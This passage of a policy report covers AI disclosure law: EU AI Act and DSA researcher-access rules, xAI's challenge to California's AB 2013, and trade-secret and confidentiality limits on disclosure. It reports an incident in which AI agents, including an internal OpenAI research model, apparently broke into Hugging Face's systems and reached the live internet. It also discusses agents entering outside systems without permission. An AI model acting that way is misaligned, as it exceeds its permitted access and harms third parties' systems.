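The Commission obtained answers within months of gaining its powers, but it has not announced a model evaluation or a fine under these rules. It also has few people to check what it receives. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Uuk describes an open letter in which three non-profit groups and several researchers warned that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what companies say about themselves. They urged the EU to build its own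 capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026, just before enforcement began. It left Articles 91 and 92 unchanged. Its best-known delays apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, which a different part of the Act covers.

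### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The biggest legal obstacle to the Commission's case may be Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption probably puts the attack outside the Act's reporting duty. OpenAI has said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it never released. Euractiv reported that OpenAI nevertheless notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act.

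The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* takes the opposite view. It points out that another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. This is probably the Commission's simplest argument, though OpenAI could reply that the released model played only a small part or that the company was testing a different version.

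The Commission could also argue that the agents' activity on the live internet was "testing in real world conditions", which the exemption does not cover. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an agent that reaches the internet by accident doesn't fit that definition well.

A third argument is that the AI Act may cover models used only inside the company that developed them. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but the exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. A powerful model that staff rely on for their daily work might therefore be covered even if no customer has used it, though a model that the company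 was only testing probably would not be.

These arguments matter less for the duty to answer questions, because OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models covered by the Act and the Commission already has authority over them. Either company could object that the Commission doesn't need information about exempt tests to judge its compliance. But the Commission can't tell whether a test was exempt until it knows which models were involved and what staff were using them for.

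### How researchers obtain data from platforms

Under the AI Act, only officials can obtain information on request, but Article 40 of the DSA lets academics and other independent researchers study a platform's internal data and publish their results. Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large.

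A researcher applies to the *digital services coordinator*, the national regulator, in the country where the platform has its European base. For many of the biggest platforms, including Instagram and X, that country is Ireland. Applicants can also go through the coordinator in their own country, which gives an initial opinion. They have to show that:

- they belong to a research organisation and are independent of commercial interests
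- they have disclosed who is paying for the work
- they can keep the data secure
- they need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU, or how well the platform is reducing one
- they will publish the results free of charge.

The coordinator has up to 80 working days to decide. If it approves the application, it sends the platform the request, with a deadline and the conditions of access. For sensitive data, it might require the researcher to work inside a secure computing environment and take away only the results.

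The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously weaken its security or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request. The coordinator has 15 days to decide. A claim of trade secrecy therefore starts a negotiation about how the researcher will see the data, and the coordinator, not the platform, makes the final decision.

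Meta's published estimate and its undisclosed survey gave very different impressions of how many teenagers see self-harm content on Instagram in a given week. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a researcher could ask for records of what a sample of teenagers saw and calculate the weekly figure without relying on either of Meta's numbers or waiting for someone to sue.

The researcher would first have to know such records exist. A Commission regulation that took effect on 29 October 2025 therefore requires each platform to publish a *data inventory*, an overview of the data it holds. The inventory might list logs of the posts the platform recommends, broken down by users' age. The platform writes the inventory, so it could omit data or describe it vaguely, but researchers may also request data that is not listed.

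Inventories are better at revealing types of data than particular findings. The Commission gives the results of experiments on new features as an example of what researchers can request. An entry for "user experiments" would give a researcher a reason to ask for a list of them, which might include a study like Meta's Project Mercury. If the inventory listed only posts, clicks and advertisements, outsiders would know no more about Mercury than Congress did.

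The procedure is also slow. A researcher who applied on the first day, in October 2025, could have waited until late February 2026 for the coordinator's decision. An objection from the platform could have added another month before any data arrived. That is faster than the years it took for Mercury to emerge in court, but too slow to study an election two months away.

### The fine on X

The DSA's first penalty over researchers' access concerned public data, which should be much easier to obtain. A separate provision of Article 40 requires the largest platforms to let qualified researchers, including those at non-profit groups, use data that anyone can see on the site. Researchers need this access because collecting a million public posts by hand is impractical.

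On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA. Two were the misleading design of its paid blue checkmarks and the poor state of its public advertising archive. The third, which reportedly accounted for €40 million, was obstructing researchers. X's terms of service banned them from collecting public data automatically, and its application process put unnecessary barriers in their way. X has challenged the decision in the EU's General Court.

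In October 2025 the Commission had also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made access difficult by imposing burdensome procedures on researchers, who often ended up with partial or unreliable data. If platforms resist sharing public posts, coordinators should expect more resistance over internal experiments.

### Could researchers get the same right over AI models?

The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. The scientific panel can prompt the Commission to request information, and the Commission may appoint panel members to evaluate a model. But academics cannot apply to the AI Office for a developer's data, and the experts who do see it must keep it confidential.

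The AI Act's code of practice comes closest to an access right. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with fewer safeguards, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They also agree not to take legal action against evaluators who act in good faith. However, the developer chooses the evaluators, using criteria it publishes. Under the DSA, a public authority chooses the researchers, so a platform cannot reject one merely because of an unflattering earlier study.

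Researchers have proposed going further. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examines what kinds of access outside researchers need and recommends special interfaces for them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts. It also suggests letting independent bodies such as universities help decide who qualifies, so that companies cannot favour friendly researchers. Both proposals concern access to models, and neither would create a legal right to the developer's internal test results or incident records.

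The DSA could cover part of the gap. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation. Once the Commission designates such a service, researchers can request data about its risks, such as how it answers teenagers who ask about self-harm. They would have a much weaker claim to records of how an unreleased model behaved in a test, because Article 40 covers the risks of the designated service.

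A full AI equivalent of the DSA's access rules would need an inventory of safety tests as well as one of data. Developers could be required to list every major evaluation by model, subject and date, without the results. A biologist could then see that a company had tested whether a model helps people make pathogens, and apply to examine the method and scores in a secure room. Some results would be too dangerous to publish, so the DSA's requirement to publish findings would need an exception. The regulator would have to decide when the exception applied, because a developer could describe almost any embarrassing result as dangerous.

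## xAI's challenge to California's training-data law: limits on compelled disclosure

In the United States, companies can challenge disclosure laws as unconstitutional. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is bringing such a challenge against AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. AB 2013 is mainly a consumer law, but the courts' reasoning about it will also affect laws on safety tests and incidents.

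### What AB 2013 requires

Governor Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems, and substantial updates to them, that developers have offered to the Californian public since the start of 2022. Developers of any size must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes the 12 topics a summary must cover, which include:

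- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serves the system's purpose
- the types of data and the number of data points, for which a range is enough
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether copyright or other rights protect any of it
- whether the data includes personal information
- whether and why the developer cleaned the data, and when it was collected.

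The law exempts systems used only for security, systems used only for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. It has no procedure for keeping an item confidential and sets no penalty of its own. California would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, which the state is also using against OpenAI.

### The lawsuit so far

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and asked the court to block it permanently, according to Goodwin (2026), a law firm. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. He saw "a distinct possibility of prevailing" for xAI, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but a company must show that it is likely to win.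 Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and Bernal paused his own proceedings. The appeals judges heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. Their decision will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief. Until then, the law remains in force.

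xAI makes three claims: that the law compels it to speak, takes its property without paying, and is too vague to obey. On vagueness, xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) points out that the law doesn't define "dataset" and gives no clue whether a summary should be "100 words or 100 pages". It is also unclear whether the law covers only the data that trained a model or everything the developer tried along the way.

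This is a fair criticism of the drafting, but it weakens xAI's other claims. If a page describing broad sources satisfies the law, xAI can comply without revealing any secret. It had already posted a limited summary that, by its own account, revealed none. California argues that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The state has its own difficulty in explaining the limits of its position. Popular AI reports that one of the appeals judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information would end.

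### Facts, opinions and free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. How hard a disclosure law is to defend depends largely on what it requires companies to say.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to mention the costs. The Court reasoned that a business has little constitutional interest in withholding accurate facts about its services from customers.

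Courts are much stricter when a company has to reveal its opinions. An earlier California law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. According to Midpage, a legal research service, the first judge upheld the reports under *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). It reasoned that a platform takes a position on a contested political question when it explains what it considers extremism, so it applied the strictest test, which the state was unlikely to pass. The court indicated that requiring a platform to disclose its existing terms of service might be different, because reciting them only states a fact.

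| Test | What the state must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | The statement is factual and uncontroversial, relates reasonably to a substantial public interest and is not unduly burdensome | Labels giving meat's country of origin |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no broader than necessary | Oregon's reports on drug prices |
| Strict scrutiny | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | A platform's views on hate speech |

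xAI wants strict scrutiny for AB 2013. It argues that the exemptions for security and defence favour some viewpoints over others, and that legislators' wish to expose biased data shows they want to influence what Grok says. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit supporting California, replies that the summary is like an ingredient label, which a company writes in its own words. Its brief adds that xAI itself compared training data to ingredients at a hearing, when it was arguing that the data was secret. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also supports a relaxed test in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

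Two topics in the law are less purely factual than the rest, because they require a developer to explain how its data serves the system's purpose and why it cleaned the data. But saying that medical textbooks improve a chatbot's medical answers is very different from defining hate speech, and most of AB 2013 is more like a requirement to list ingredients on a label.

Bernal chose intermediate scrutiny, relying partly on the Ninth Circuit's 2025 decision to uphold Oregon's drug-price reporting law. PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, has asked the Supreme Court to review that decision. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* (2026) summarises the first question as whether a state can justify requiring such reports merely by aiming to correct "information asymmetries" about a product. On 22 June 2026 the Court asked for the federal government's views. It does this for about a dozen petitions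 a year, according to Morgan's *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (2026). A ruling for the drug companies would make AB 2013 harder to defend, though Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology says older Ninth Circuit decisions would still support it.

### Where a risk assessment falls

Safety reports usually mix facts with judgements. The closest comparison is with two California climate laws. SB 253 requires large companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to describe how climate change threatens their finances. According to the law firm FBT Gibbons, the district court treated the emissions figures as factual statements under *Zauderer* but applied intermediate scrutiny to the risk reports.

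In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit paused SB 261 during an appeal but let SB 253 proceed, according to *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025). FBT Gibbons thought this might lead to a clearer line between "compelled data and compelled narrative". It also noted a simpler explanation for the different rulings, that companies faced SB 261's deadline first.

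If that distinction holds, a count of the times an AI agent entered outside computers or a model's score on a test of biological knowledge would resemble an emissions figure. A statement that the remaining risk of a catastrophe is acceptable would be more like a climate-risk report. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, so part of the law might face the stricter test. It would still be easier to defend than AB 587, because a developer would describe the dangers of its own product rather than its views on other people's speech.

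Disagreement among scientists makes a compelled warning harder to defend. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit rejected California's required cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, because many regulators did not think it caused cancer. Courts may therefore be least willing to uphold a warning when the evidence is new and disputed, as it was for PFOA in tap water. California had also dictated what the glyphosate warning said, whereas a developer that writes its own risk assessment can explain why it disagrees.

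Legislators can avoid much of the problem by asking for the test method, the score and the threshold the company set in advance. Readers can then check the disclosure and draw their own conclusions.

### When forced publication takes property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Trade secrets count as property, and publishing one destroys it because competitors keep what they learn.

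xAI claims secrets in the sources of its data, the amount it uses and its cleaning methods. A rival that learned of an unusual source could go and get the same data. To show that it takes reasonable steps to protect this information, xAI says its staff sign confidentiality agreements and can open only the datasets they need, for as long as a project needs them.

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the EPA health and safety data to get permission to sell pesticides, and Congress later allowed the agency to publish much of it. The Supreme Court asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed over each set of data.

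| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then provided | Would publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | EPA could publish health and safety data | No |

A government therefore takes less legal risk in requiring publication if it announces the rule before companies submit their data. Even when publication is a taking, the usual remedy is compensation, and Monsanto could not block the law. xAI says California provides no way to obtain compensation.

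xAI began developing models in early 2023, before legislators introduced AB 2013 in January 2024. Its claim is strongest for Grok-1 and Grok-2, which it released before Newsom signed the bill, and weaker for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which it released in 2025. But notice of the law may not be enough by itself to defeat the claim, because Monsanto also received a valuable licence in return for its data, and xAI needs no licence to offer a chatbot.

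xAI also relies on *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a 2002 decision by the federal appeals court in Boston. Massachusetts had required cigarette makers to list every brand's ingredients by weight, and the state could publish the lists if that might reduce risks to public health. The court struck the law down. Its judges did not agree on a single opinion, but the lead opinion said that a state destroying valuable secrets should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect".

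xAI says that AB 2013 fails this standard because consumers care about how a model performs, so only competitors would use the summaries. However, Massachusetts demanded something close to a recipe. AB 2013 expressly requires only a high-level summary, so *Reilly* would be a better precedent against a law that required a complete list of datasets and the proportions in which a developer mixed them.

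The Ninth Circuit was less sympathetic to drug companies. Oregon may publish their trade secrets when it considers that to be in the public interest. According to PhRMA (2026), the court held that drugmakers have no reasonable expectation of secrecy because governments regulate their industry heavily. The Supreme Court petition also challenges that reasoning. California could not easily extend it to AI developers, which face much less regulation.

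A requirement to disclose safety results should be easier to defend against a property claim than a requirement to disclose training data. Rivals would learn little about how to build a model from a score showing that it can help someone make a pathogen, though they might learn more from a detailed description of the test.

### Reporting in confidence, and what the public loses

A law that requires companies to disclose information only to a regulator avoids most of these problems. The company does not have to say anything to the public, and its trade secrets keep their value if officials must protect them.

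Keeping the disclosed information confidential does not fully protect a disclosure law from constitutional challenge. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state the names of their major donors, even though the state was supposed to keep the names private. But that decision was based on donors' freedom of association, and disclosing a developer's safety tests raises no obvious equivalent concern.

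A drawback of confidentiality is that outsiders may never see the information. The federal Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records, but exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. When companies were required to submit information, many courts for decades let the agency withhold it only if releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to collect in future.

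The Supreme Court rejected the requirement of competitive harm in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, had asked the US Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps. The Court held that business information is confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It did not decide whether the promise is always necessary.

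A company can now meet much of this standard just by keeping all its safety tests private. Under a 2016 amendment, an agency must also foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects before withholding a record, but courts have disagreed about how much that adds. The Act covers only federal agencies. States have their own public records laws, and SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's.

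A journalist whose request for a record fails may still learn that the record exists. But outside scientists cannot check it for mistakes, customers cannot use it to choose between products, and voters cannot tell whether the regulator ignored a warning. Doctors similarly lacked access to the full antidepressant results while the FDA held them.

Congress can reduce this loss by deciding in advance that some information does not deserve secrecy. The Toxic Substances Control Act, for example, generally denies confidentiality to health and safety studies, though DuPont could still keep secret the names of the chemicals in its rat studies.

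### Between secrecy and publication

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that a company may invoke trade secrecy for its own benefit at the public's expense, so regulators should not accept the claim at face value. They also argue that disclosure need not be all or nothing, because the law can treat a competitor, a regulator and a person denied a loan by an algorithm differently, according to the information each needs.

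They propose disclosure in stages. A company using software to select job applicants would first disclose how often the software makes mistakes and how those mistakes fall on different groups, which would not reveal how the software works. If the software rejected women who deserved an interview far more often than men who did, the company would have to explain why, and a regulator could demand more disclosure if the explanation was poor.

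An AI developer could similarly publish how often its agents enter outside systems without permission. If the rate were high, the developer would have to let an auditor see the underlying records. As with incident reports, a developer that searched carelessly would find fewer cases and look safer.

Protective orders already give some outsiders access to training data during lawsuits. xAI cites one from *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case brought by authors, as proof that courts consider such data valuable. The same order allowed the authors' lawyers and experts to inspect data on a secured computer with no internet connection, so a court can protect a secret without keeping it from everyone. A regulator could give independent researchers similarly secured access, as European coordinators can under the Digital Services Act.

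*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five levels of access to training data. AB 2013 requires parts of the first two.

| Level | What outsiders receive | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset information | Sources, size and processing, and whether the data includes personal information | Whether the description is accurate |
| Supply-chain information | How the developer collected or licensed data, and who labelled it | Whether people really consented |
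| Membership access | A yes or no answer on whether a particular document is in the data | Anything about documents nobody thinks to ask about |
| Subset access | Samples or parts of the data | What is in the rest |
| Full access | The complete dataset | Whether the developer left something out |

Membership access is a useful compromise because it lets an illustrator find out whether a model trained on her drawings, while competitors do not get a list of sources. However, a rival could reconstruct such a list by submitting millions of documents, so the developer would need to limit the number of queries. Copies and partial matches also make a plain yes or no hard to give.

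### Why valid disclosure laws can still fail

The public may learn very little from a disclosure law even if it survives in court. Shen and colleagues identify three gaps between the aims of data-disclosure laws and their results.

The *specification gap* is the difference between a law's stated goal and the information it requires. Supporters of AB 2013 say it will help parents avoid chatbots trained on images of child sexual abuse, which researchers have found in several prominent datasets. A parent could identify such a chatbot if its developer named one of those datasets. But Popular AI found that OpenAI's and xAI's summaries name only broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material. Similarly, if a developer's summary discloses that the training data includes personal information, people still can't tell whether theirs is included.

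The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone checks. Outsiders can rarely test a developer's summary of its training data by prompting the model, because a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it. The model's answers also cannot show whether people consented to the use of their data. According to Shen and colleagues, challenges to a false description may have to come from data workers, suppliers or consumers who know it is false. California's justice department has asked for money to monitor compliance with AB 2013, but extra staff could not verify a summary without access to the underlying data.

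The *impact gap* is the gap between publishing information and changing what companies or the public do. Shen and colleagues review earlier research that found most people neither understand nor use the mass of information that disclosure laws produce. Publication can still help, since a journalist or a hospital buying software may read what most customers ignore. But somebody has to be able to act on the information, by choosing another product, suing or changing a rule.

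For the specification gap, Shen and colleagues recommend working out the minimum disclosure each goal requires. Lawmakers can then demand more revealing information, or researchers can develop ways to verify a company's claims while revealing less. Existing techniques can sometimes confirm that a model was trained on the data its developer disclosed. Detecting undisclosed data is much harder unless the tester already suspects what it is. Shen and colleagues think the other two gaps depend more on institutions, including who has the resources and incentives to check disclosures.

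Closing these gaps can create new legal risks. xAI argues that AB 2013 is unconstitutional partly because the summaries it requires do so little for consumers. California could respond by requiring more detail, but that would strengthen xAI's claim that the state is taking its trade secrets. One way to avoid this is to give the detailed records to an auditor bound by confidentiality, and to publish the summary with the auditor's finding on whether it is accurate and complete.
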